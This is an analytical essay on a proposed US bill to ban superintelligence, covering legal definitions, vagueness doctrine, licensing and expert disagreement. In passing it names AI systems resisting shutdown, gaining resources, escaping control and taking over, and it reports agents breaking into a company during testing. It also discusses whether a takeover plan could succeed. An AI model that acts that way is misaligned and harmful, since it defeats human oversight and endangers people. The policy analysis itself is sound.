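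Aguirre starts from a doubt about "human level" that applies to every breadth threshold. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay, points out that people differ enormously at any kind of mental work, so there is no single human level to reach. It therefore uses a ladder of terms:

- "human-competitive" systems, which perform tasks at an average human level
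- "expert-competitive" systems, which perform most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy
- "full" AGI, which does roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously at or beyond expert level
- superintelligence, which outperforms "collective human expertise"

Aguirre's "full AGI" is much stronger than AGI in the usual sense, and he defines superintelligence by comparison with humanity as a whole. S. 5493 would ban many systems that he would place two levels below superintelligence.

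As a legal test, the combination would require a system to meet every condition, as S. 2938 does. It would exclude most commercial tools, including a broadly capable assistant that acts only on request. It would also miss the narrow pathogen tool and a superhuman adviser that only answers questions but could persuade its owner to do almost anything.

Autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to leave out and add later. A short program that feeds a model's answers back to it as new instructions will keep the model working for hours. A developer could sell the model without that program and let customers write their own. Drafters could count any autonomy that is easy to add, but nearly every capable general model would then count as autonomous. The test would then depend only on generality and intelligence, which together amount to a breadth threshold.

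### Levels in company safety frameworks

The big AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities, set levels for each, and promise safeguards when a model reaches those levels. OpenAI's framework has two main levels, High and Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and launched it the same week, with limits on who could use its most powerful cyber abilities.

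OpenAI must add protections to a model that gets the top rating on its scale, but it can still sell the model. The rating also covers only one field, so it is no evidence that Astra exceeds people in most domains, and Astra completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The rating is more relevant to the disempowerment threshold and to the hacking trait, where OpenAI's own judgement would help a prosecutor.

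That is a reason not to write these ratings into a ban. Companies rate their own models, and they would be less candid if an honest rating could send somebody to prison. Anthropic's report of August 2026 shows how much discretion a company already has. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that it had plausibly exceeded it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

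Although 1.97 is less than 2, the uncertainty in such a figure is many times larger than the gap, so "about two" would have been more informative. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low, and it let METR check.

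The two also differ about Anthropic's thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, goes further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that on her reading of the company's policy, Anthropic has also crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

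### How the substitutes compare

The entries in this table are judgements, and several would change with the drafting.

| Substitute | Measurable before training? | Ease of evasion | Over-inclusion | Under-inclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precursor traits | no, though smaller or earlier models give hints | moderate: a developer can hide or block an ability | high: covers leading models of 2026 | dangerous abilities that nobody listed |
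| Training compute | yes | easy to exploit as methods improve, but hard to hide a large run | high at 10²⁵ | small specialised models and efficient general ones |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence | no | easy, unless added autonomy counts | low | narrow lethal tools and persuasive advisers |
| Company levels | no | easy: the company sets and applies them | varies with each company's framework | unlisted risks and companies with no framework |

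Compute is the only one of these thresholds that a regulator can check before training begins. It is too crude to decide whether anyone goes to prison and would work better as a trigger for testing. Roll Call reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would require companies to submit plans before they develop a model, and a plan can state how much compute the company intends to use. A regulator could then test every model above a low figure, such as 10²⁴ operations, for the listed traits at intervals during training. A false alarm would cause the developer only some delay and expense, so lawmakers could set the figure low and cut it as methods improved. Narrow biological models would need a separate trigger, perhaps based on the kind of data they learn from, because some of the most dangerous ones may never come near any compute limit.

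## Criminal penalties and the need for fair notice

Under S. 5493, someone could go to prison because a jury wrongly classified a model as superintelligent. Because prison is at stake, American courts require criminal laws to be clearer than most business regulations, and clearer than a philosophical definition needs to be.

### Who could go to prison

The maximum sentence is 20 years. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* applied it to "persons" generally and listed penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules. According to Tom's Guide, the introduced bill limits prison to certain company decision-makers and individuals not affiliated with a company. An engineer who trained an illegal model on an executive's orders might then escape prison, while a hobbyist who trained one at home would not. Sparing the engineer makes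 some sense, since the executive could have cancelled the project, but it gives engineers less reason to refuse such orders.

The word "circumvent" could also cause disputes. If a company keeps a training run just below the compute limit so that the pause on advanced AI doesn't apply, a prosecutor could say it was circumventing the law, even though the company would say it was obeying it.

Companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk explains that it would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and end its business permanently. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* instead reports that the government could break companies up, which is a much milder penalty. After the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, several of the resulting companies became giants. Tom's Guide adds that a company could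 forfeit intellectual property and assets associated with a violation.

Most American companies are chartered by a state, often Delaware, so the federal government usually has no charter to cancel. Reason mentions "federally chartered AI companies", which suggests that the bill would require some developers to obtain a federal charter. Forfeiture also raises a problem, because forfeited property normally goes to the government, which could end up owning the superintelligence. Presumably to prevent this, the new department would "supervise the destruction" of any such system, according to the sponsors' release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted.

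The sponsors' comparison of the bill's penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons is accurate for some nuclear offences. Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme carries up to 20 years in prison. But the Atomic Energy Act sets a minimum of 25 years for knowingly taking part in the unauthorised development of an atomic weapon, which is longer than the bill's maximum sentence.

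### Recklessness

Tom's Guide and Reason report that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations, and Reason counts this among the bill's faults. In American criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. For example, a driver who speeds past a school knowing that children may be crossing is reckless, while one who never noticed the school is at most negligent.

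If the bill uses the word in this sense, a prosecutor would have to prove that an executive knew of a substantial risk that a model would meet the definition. This could favour complacent executives, because someone who sincerely thinks the idea is nonsense hasn't consciously disregarded a risk. An executive who has publicly warned that AI may escape human control, however, has given the prosecutor some evidence of that knowledge.

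Warnings from staff would also matter at trial. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks an "existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely outcome of the current path. Such a general fear wouldn't prove much about any particular model. But if an engineer wrote to an executive that the next model might meet the legal definition, a jury could treat the message as proof that the executive knew. Some companies would respond by discouraging such messages, the opposite of what the ban's supporters want.

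The recklessness requirement protects a developer whose model turns out to be more capable than anyone expected. It gives much less protection to a developer who knows all the model's test scores but not whether "human" in the definition means an ordinary adult or the best expert, because ignorance of the law is normally no defence. That developer would have to argue that the law was too vague.

### What the Supreme Court requires

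The US Constitution forbids the government from taking away anyone's liberty without due process of law. The Supreme Court has long held that an excessively vague criminal law breaks this rule, because people need fair notice of what is illegal, and police, prosecutors and juries need standards that stop them from enforcing the law arbitrarily.

*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) illustrates the danger of arbitrary enforcement. A California law required people who wandered the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification when a police officer asked. Police detained or arrested Edward Lawson, a Black man who liked long walks, about 15 times in two years. The Court struck the law down because it left each officer to decide whether a walker's identification was good enough.

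*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is more useful for judging S. 5493, because it concerned a law about risk. Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon, which normally carried a maximum sentence of ten years. The Armed Career Criminal Act required at least 15 years if the offender had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The Act counted burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent felonies, along with any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another".

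One of Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. To decide whether that was a violent felony, a judge had to ignore what Johnson had done, imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime, and estimate how dangerous that imaginary case was. The Supreme Court found it unclear both how to estimate the risk and how much risk was enough. The Court had tried to make sense of the clause in four earlier cases, and lower courts still disagreed about it when the Court struck it down.

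The government argued that some crimes clearly fell within the clause. The Court answered that a few clear cases don't make a vague law constitutional. The Court had already struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would certainly have broken it.

The Court said, however, that a law may apply an imprecise standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. The fault in Johnson's case was that judges had to apply such a standard to a crime they had imagined.

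### Applying *Johnson* to the two thresholds

S. 5493 isn't law and no court has considered it, so the following argument draws on *Johnson* and related cases and is not an established legal view. Legal scholar Fred Cate was complaining about notice when he asked "How will we know?" about the ban in Bloomington, but he was discussing a different text.

In the definition **"exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains,"** the words "exceeds" and "most" are fairly precise by the standards of criminal law. The uncertainty arises because the definition doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with or which domains to count. A judge would have to imagine a typical human, much as judges before *Johnson* imagined a typical burglary. But once the judge had chosen the humans and the domains, experts could measure the rest on the real system.

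A court might make those choices itself to save the law. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court faced a vague law against depriving people of "honest services" and narrowed it to bribes and kickbacks. A court could likewise limit the breadth condition to systems that beat the best humans in most domains on any reasonable list of domains. Companies would then have fair notice, but the ban would cover far fewer systems. The court might also refuse to narrow the law. The justices in *Skilling* could draw a core meaning from decades of earlier rulings, and in *United States v. Davis* (2019) the Court said that writing a clearer law is Congress's job.

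The phrase "sufficient capabilities to … disempower humanity" has both of the uncertainties that made the clause in *Johnson* unconstitutionally vague. A judge would have to imagine a takeover attempt under conditions that the text doesn't specify, then decide how likely success must be for the capabilities to be "sufficient." Judges would also have no past takeover attempts to draw on, whereas they had seen many burglaries when they applied the clause in *Johnson*.

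The government could reasonably reply that the clause in *Johnson* made judges ignore the facts, whereas a court applying S. 5493 could examine a particular system and its test results. That difference might persuade some judges, but the tests would measure smaller abilities, and someone would still have to imagine how those abilities could combine to defeat humanity.

The disempowerment condition looks more vulnerable to a challenge over fair notice, but the breadth condition may be more open to arbitrary enforcement in the next few years. If "human" means a typical adult, several companies' models might already meet the breadth condition, and a prosecutor could charge one company and leave its rivals alone. Congress could greatly reduce that problem by specifying which humans the models are compared with and publishing a list of domains. No amendment that simple would fix the word "sufficient"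 in the disempowerment condition.

A court could strike down the disempowerment condition in S. 5493 and still enforce the breadth condition, because the bill joins its conditions with "or". In *Johnson*, the Court similarly struck down only the clause about risk and left the named crimes in force.

Companies would find a vagueness challenge harder to win than individuals would. The Supreme Court tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation, partly because a business can consult lawyers and ask the regulator what a rule means. A company facing dissolution would argue that the penalty is too severe for the more relaxed standard. It could cite *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), in which the Court applied its strict test to deportation even though deportation is civil.

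### Bombs, germs and designer drugs

American law already has definitions for several other dangerous things.

| What the law forbids | How it defines the thing | State of mind | Longest sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic weapons | a device using atomic energy whose principal purpose is to be, or to develop, a weapon | knowledge | life |
| Biological weapons | a germ or toxin for use as a weapon | knowledge | life |
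| Drug analogues | a substance much like a banned drug, for people to consume | knowledge | usually 20 years |
| Superintelligence under S. 5493 | a system's performance or capabilities | recklessness is enough | 20 years |

The definition of an atomic weapon combines a physical feature with a purpose. A nuclear power station also uses atomic energy, but it is legal with a licence because it isn't meant to be a weapon. Drafters could pair two tests in the same way, so that each excludes cases the other wrongly includes. They would struggle to find a physical feature, because a developer would probably train a superintelligence on the same chips as a customer-service chatbot. A purpose test would be no easier to write. Hardly any company intends to disempower humanity, and a ban on aiming for superintelligence would mainly affect companies that state that aim publicly, which they could stop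 doing.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Because the convention doesn't list forbidden germs, it covers ones that nobody had discovered in 1972. It also lets a laboratory keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but not a tonne.

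A law on AI could copy the convention's justification test, under which a peaceful purpose makes a vaccine laboratory lawful. A hospital's model for reading scans doesn't need to be able to break into computers, so a regulator could ask why it has that ability. The test works badly for general models, because their developers can say that almost any ability serves some customer's peaceful purpose. It also wouldn't prevent the disaster that many supporters of the ban fear most, in which a company builds a superintelligence for a peaceful purpose such as curing cancer and loses control of it.

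Drug analogues are the closest match. Chemists used to evade drug laws by changing a molecule slightly, so in 1986 Congress extended the ban on the most tightly controlled drugs to substances that are "substantially similar" in chemical structure and have, or are meant to have, a similar effect. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal trial court in Colorado found the law too vague to apply to one drug after chemists disagreed about whether it resembled a banned one.

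The Supreme Court considered the federal law on drug analogues in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had sold "bath salts", which people took for their cocaine-like effects, labeled as not for human consumption. The Court held that prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue. McFadden also argued that the law was vague, and the Court answered that requiring knowledge reduces that problem.

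S. 5493 has a less familiar definition than the drug law and, on the reported wording, a weaker state-of-mind requirement, recklessness. Requiring knowledge instead would affect the bill's two thresholds very differently. An executive can know from test scores that a model beats people in most domains, but hardly anyone could know that a model was able to disempower humanity, so the second threshold would become almost impossible to prosecute under. This may be why the sponsors chose recklessness.

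The drug law's similarity test would be worth copying, but only once there is something to compare a new system with. The test relies on a list of drugs that the government has already banned, and there is no banned superintelligence to put on such a list. A regulator could start the list with an existing model that had shown a forbidden ability, such as hacking into computers. The law would then cover any close copy, so a developer couldn't avoid it by retraining the model slightly and renaming it.

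### Leaving the line to an agency

Congress could also write a general standard and let experts list the systems that meet it. The crime would then be building or keeping a listed system, or training a large model without a licence. A jury could quickly decide whether a company had a licence.

American law already controls dangerous germs and toxins through both a broad ban and a specific list. Making a biological weapon is punishable by up to life in prison, and the law defines that crime by purpose. Two government departments also keep a list of dangerous germs and toxins, and anyone who knowingly possesses a listed one without the required registration faces up to five years in prison. The list gives people notice of which ones require registration, and the weapons ban applies even to those that aren't listed. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023) took a similar approach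 to AI, with registration and licences for high-risk systems and a ban on certain others.

The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would have many of the necessary powers. Tom's Guide reports that companies would need its authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying advanced models and its approval to deploy them. The department could also inspect models before release and order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. The summary of 3 September also describes a board of experts that would give independent scientific and technical advice.

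Neither account mentions a power to define superintelligence or list the systems that qualify, but TechRadar expects regulators to decide when improvements across a broad range of abilities become unacceptable. If Congress wants regulators to make that decision, it should explicitly give the department the power, because under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) courts do not defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute merely because the statute is ambiguous.

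In that case, herring-fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers the government required on their boats. The law didn't specify who should pay. The Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear law means instead of deferring to the agency, although they may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

If the department issued guidance defining "most domains" as at least six of a particular ten, a judge could read the statute differently and prefer another list. But under *Loper Bright*, Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term. If S. 5493 directed the department to choose the domains and the comparator by regulation, a judge would check whether the department had stayed within its authority and reasoned properly, not whether the judge would have chosen the same domains. *Loper Bright* also did not change the deference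 that courts give to an agency's findings of fact, such as a model's score on a test.

This matters even more in a criminal case. The Supreme Court had already said in *Abramski v. United States* (2014) that courts, not the government, interpret criminal laws. The department would therefore need to issue a binding regulation. Guidance posted on its website wouldn't protect a developer from conviction or provide grounds for one.

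Congress may give an agency this much power over a crime if it supplies a standard. *Touby v. United States* (1991) concerned two people convicted of making a drug after the government had temporarily added it to the banned list. Congress had allowed such additions when they were necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, and the Court unanimously upheld the arrangement. A law requiring the department to list "whatever it considers too intelligent" would be much harder to defend in court.

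Delegation has political risks too. A future president who opposed the ban could appoint a department head who listed nothing or licensed everything. Congress could limit this risk by writing a minimum into the statute. For example, the statute could make any system better than the best humans in nine of ten named domains illegal, whatever the department says. The domains would still need careful tests, but the department couldn't quietly end the ban.

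S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, avoids most of these difficulties because it attaches no prison sentence to its definition of superintelligence. A company that deployed an advanced system without complying with the testing programme would pay at least $1 million a day. According to the text reproduced on Congress.wiki, the Secretary of Energy would have 360 days to recommend a permanent federal framework to Congress, so the government would learn from tests before it decided what to forbid. The bill's weakness is that a company could build a superintelligence during those 360 days, and a very rich company could afford the minimum fine.

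Sanders plans to revive his bill in January, according to TechRadar, so he could still separate the definition from the prison sentence. The department could decide that a system meets the definition and order its owner to shut it down. Only people who disobeyed the order would face prison, so anyone prosecuted would have been warned. An order would come too late for a system that had already copied itself elsewhere, so the department would still have to license large training runs before they began.

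## Why experts disagree

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Casar replied that experts were warning it could kill countless people. Common Dreams, which reported both remarks, thought Trump didn't know that the word had a specific meaning. He was using it for AI in general, while Casar meant machines far more capable than people, so they weren't really disagreeing about superintelligence.

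Other disputes would continue even if everyone used the word "superintelligence" in the same way. Experts would still have very different expectations of it, and even those who expected the same things could want different laws because they disagree about how bad a mistake would be.

### Rival uses of the word

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its one-sentence demand doesn't define the term, but its preamble mentions companies that aim to build a superintelligence able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. "All humans" is clearer than Bostrom's "humans", though it could mean each person separately or everyone working together.

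Others who described the letter changed the wording of its definition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) explained superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans". Marketing AI Institute kept the reference to cognitive tasks but left out how far AI would have to outperform humans on them. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and they probably didn't all have the same kind of AI in mind.

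The signatories disagree about what they asked for. One of them wrote in Asia Times that the letter was an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike a 2023 letter that called for a temporary pause. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it wasn't a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The text supports both readings because it calls for a prohibition but also states the conditions for lifting it.

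AI companies use "superintelligence" to describe something they want to sell. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promised "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that knows its users well and helps them reach their own goals. In an August 2026 essay, quoted by Gizmodo, he argued that the best way to avoid the risks is to "distribute it widely" and let every person direct it. His best argument is that nobody can dominate everyone else if everyone has the same power. But this works only if people can direct the AI, which the other side doubts.

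In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described "humanist superintelligence" as AI that always works for people, stays within limits and tends to specialise in fields such as medicine. The terms "personal" and "humanist" describe whom the AI serves but don't specify how capable it has to be.

| Who uses the word | What it covers | A system that beats every doctor but can do nothing else | A spam filter |
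| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute | AI far better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | no | no |
| Meta | an assistant that helps each user reach their own goals | unclear | no |
| Microsoft | very capable AI that serves people and stays within limits | yes, if it stays within them | no |
| Trump's executive order | everything that federal law calls AI | yes | yes |

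### What Trump's order does to a statutory term

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in letters, reports, websites and other documents that aren't statutes. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which reprints the text, describes the aim as improving AI's poor public image.

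The executive order gives "super intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* traces that meaning to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Like S. 2938, the Act refers to "human-defined objectives", so its definition raises the same doubt about systems that choose their own objectives.

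A president can't amend a statute by executive order, so "artificial intelligence" still means what it did before in any law that uses the term. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the order changes no statute, puts no obligations on private companies and contains no penalties. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department has extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles but has not changed legal language.

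If S. 5493 passed while the order was still in effect, the officials enforcing the ban would have to write "super intelligence" when referring to any chatbot and "artificial superintelligence" when referring to the systems they were supposed to destroy.

The order could matter more later because it gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities described in its opening section. That section describes AI as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking creativity, but it includes nothing a drafter could measure. Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public.

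Official usage could also affect a case under a law that leaves "superintelligence" undefined. A prosecutor could cite thousands of federal documents that use the word for any AI, and the defendant could reply that a word with two such different meanings does not give people fair notice of what the law covers.

Trump wants companies to adopt the term too. He said in November that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, would require it. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking process and could face a free-speech challenge.

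### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Some critics call the concept of superintelligence incoherent because they don't believe in the single scale of intelligence that the word suggests, with mice near the bottom, people higher up and machines above them. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. For example, squirrels remember where they buried thousands of nuts, which most people couldn't do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter.

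Kelly's argument works well against attempts to rank systems that are strong in some abilities and weak in others, because the ranking depends on how much each ability counts. It doesn't work against a system that beats everyone at every ability, which ranks first under any weighting. Yudkowsky's definition requires roughly a system like this, and Bostrom's nearly does. Such a system may be impossible to build, but the idea is coherent.

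Critics also complain that believers in superintelligence promise a new kind of thinking but describe only ordinary thinking with improvements such as faster processing, more memory and many copies. This may be true, but it doesn't make much difference to a law, because ordinary thinking with these improvements could still give a company a large advantage over its rivals. If its staff thought 100 times faster than theirs, it could do a year's mental work in under four days.

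### Whether intelligence brings power

Russell compares our position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on a weaker but cleverer species. Geoffrey Hinton argues that there are very few cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Yoshua Bengio worries particularly about systems that act on their own and might learn to stop people from switching them off. Yudkowsky adds that our inability to describe how a superintelligence would win shouldn't reassure us, since a beginner can predict that a chess engine will win without being able to predict its moves.

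The best-known case against them is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that power, the ability to change the world, is what matters, and that people get it mainly from technology. Modern humans aren't born much cleverer than their distant ancestors were, but they can do far more. People will have AI tools too, so AI would be competing with people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to hand over important work slowly, over decades, because mistakes are expensive. They want governments to concentrate on making society resilient, and they think limiting who can have AI would make society more fragile.

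Human history gives both sides some support. People had roughly their present brains for most of the last 300,000 years without dominating the planet, so intelligence wasn't enough by itself. But an AI would begin with nearly everything people have written down and could use the same machines they do, whereas early humans started with stone tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions. They didn't expect AI to do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters more here, because a system good enough at it wouldn't need anyone to give it power deliberately.

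Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues that intelligence is "neither omniscience nor omnipotence", as quoted in *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a post criticising him. He thinks a hostile AI would still fail to take over the world, because a takeover involves too many steps that need money or depend on complex, unpredictable systems.

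Long plans fail easily, but much less often if the planner can retry failed steps. A 20-step plan with a 90% chance of success at each attempt works about 12% of the time without retries, and about 82% of the time if the planner can retry each failed step once. So Ball's argument is strong only if people would notice the first failure and stop the system.

The post replies that an AI needn't be omnipotent, only better than people. It compares AI to a tiger cub, which is harmless now but won't be in a year, and imagines a future in which AI runs armies, laboratories and power grids. This is fairly close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since in both accounts AI becomes powerful largely because people give it access. They disagree about whether people will be careful enough. Competition between companies could make people less careful, though the damage from accidents could have the opposite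 effect.

A commenter on the post objects that Ball's argument would also prove that humans can't cause human extinction. Ball might accept that, since killing everyone is hard. But overthrowing a government is much easier, and people of ordinary intelligence have done it many times. His argument is therefore more convincing against the "destruction of humanity" in S. 5493 than against the example of overthrowing the federal government, if that example is still in the bill.

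### What expert surveys measure

In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They heard from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those invited. Different respondents got different versions of the question about catastrophe.

| What probability do you put on… | Answers | Median | Mean |
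| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "future AI advances" causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. But the median for the second was twice as high, probably because the mention of losing control brought a particular story to mind. This discrepancy suggests that many of these researchers had no settled estimate and made one up when asked. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

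The combined forecast in the same survey gave an even chance that, by 2047, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For automating every occupation, it put the even chance at 2116, even though occupations are made of tasks. The forecasts are also three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result concerns only one method, so a respondent could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected superintelligence soon from a different one.

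*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on their views and their knowledge of safety research. 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who knew least about such ideas tended to worry least. Reading the arguments may make experts more worried, or experts who are already worried may be more likely to read them.

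### Whether a prohibition needs a definition

Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for a podcast, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and considers AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat. Ball still opposes the Future of Life Institute's demand for a ban. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate with the institute's co-founder recorded by Shapira, he argued that a ban has to be a law, that a law has to define superintelligence, and that any definition would prohibit things people want.

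Ball's example was a system that had solved the great open problems in mathematics, sped up science, including AI research, and was better than anyone at law and programming. He expected something like it by about 2030 and didn't think it would necessarily endanger humanity. S. 5493, which appeared the following year, would probably ban it, because greatly accelerating AI research is one of the bill's precursor traits and such a system might well exceed people in most domains too.

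He also thought that a ban would obstruct the research needed to lift it, because scientists can't tell whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one. Governments would have to license a group to do that, and that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. This is a serious problem for anyone who, like Casar, fears AI "wielded by the wrong humans".

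Tegmark surprised Ball by replying that the law needn't define superintelligence. Companies would have to show independent experts that a powerful system wouldn't, for example, teach terrorists to make bioweapons or bring down the US government. If they couldn't, the regulator would refuse permission. He compared this with medicines, where regulators require evidence about side effects in general rather than banning "drugs that cause babies to be born without limbs".

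Tegmark used thalidomide as his example and said that it harmed over a hundred thousand American babies, but it harmed roughly 10,000 worldwide and very few in the United States. The true history supports his argument better, because an American official, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the drug when its maker hadn't given her enough evidence that it was safe. She didn't have to know in advance what harm it would do.

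Ball answered that regulators don't usually ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation officials check that the turbine blades have the right chemistry and that the manufacturer manages risks properly, but they don't demand proof that a plane will never crash. Nobody has an equivalent list of checks for a general-purpose AI. He also feared that a regulator with such broad powers would attract every industry that AI threatened, until a company had to show that its model wouldn't put anyone out of work.

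Tegmark's reply is a reasonable defence of the letter. A demand doesn't have to be as exact as a statute, and campaigners demanded an end to drunk driving long before legislators set a blood alcohol limit. But as Ball pointed out, Tegmark defended the proposal partly by changing it from a prohibition into a licence. A licensing law has to define which systems need a licence, and "a system that plausible experts think could cause harm" isn't much clearer than "superintelligence". A low limit on training compute would be clearer than either.

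Ball's alternative was weaker than his criticism. He wanted companies to be free to release new technology unless they were reckless or grossly negligent, and he wanted the courts to make them pay for any harm. When Tegmark asked whom they would pay if everyone was dead, Ball conceded that liability doesn't work for such extreme risks. He also doubted that a leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during testing, before anyone had to decide whether to release them.

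The letter's condition of "strong public buy-in" is also vague. Tegmark said that 95% of Americans don't want to race to superintelligence. He probably meant the poll quoted in a comment under plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, in which 5% supported fast, unregulated development and 64% wanted nobody to build superhuman AI before developers had proved it safe. The other 31% chose neither position, so the fairer figure is 64%, which is still a large majority.

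### A rule for deciding under uncertainty

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the Sanders-Casar bill as soon as the sponsors announced it. ITIF argues that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks "remain speculative", and that China won't stop because America does. It wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development. Its objections are as much about what the United States would lose by stopping as about the evidence of risk.

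Let p be the probability that going ahead leads to catastrophe, F the cost of a needless ban and M the cost of a missed danger. A ban is a mistake only if there was no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Going ahead is a mistake only if there was danger, so its expected cost is p × M. The ban is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If M is 99 times F, the line is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. If they are equal, the line is 50%.

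Suppose two people both accept the survey's median of 5%. The first thinks a missed danger would be 99 times as bad as a needless ban, so she supports a ban at any probability above 1%. The second thinks a ban would delay cures for millions of patients, and considers a missed danger only nine times as bad as a needless ban. He would support a ban only if the probability were above 10%, so he opposes it at 5%. They could read all the same research on AI safety and still disagree about the ban. At 5%, the ban is worth it only for people who think a missed danger would be more than 19 times as bad as a needless ban.

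The rule assumes that a ban works, so it needs adjusting to account for ITIF's point about China. If a ban would prevent only a share e of the catastrophes, M becomes e × M. With M at 99 times F and a ban that works one time in ten, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify a ban rises from 1% to about 9%. If an American ban made catastrophe more likely by giving the lead to a less careful country, no probability would justify it. By the same reasoning, the case for a ban improves if other countries join. Calling the risk "speculative" also doesn't answer someone who thinks a 1% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify a ban.

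The Alliance for Secure AI, which didn't endorse the bill, is between the two camps. Roll Call reports that its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had called three weeks earlier for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. In the rule's terms, he was trying to raise e. The drawback is that companies can keep building while the two governments negotiate.

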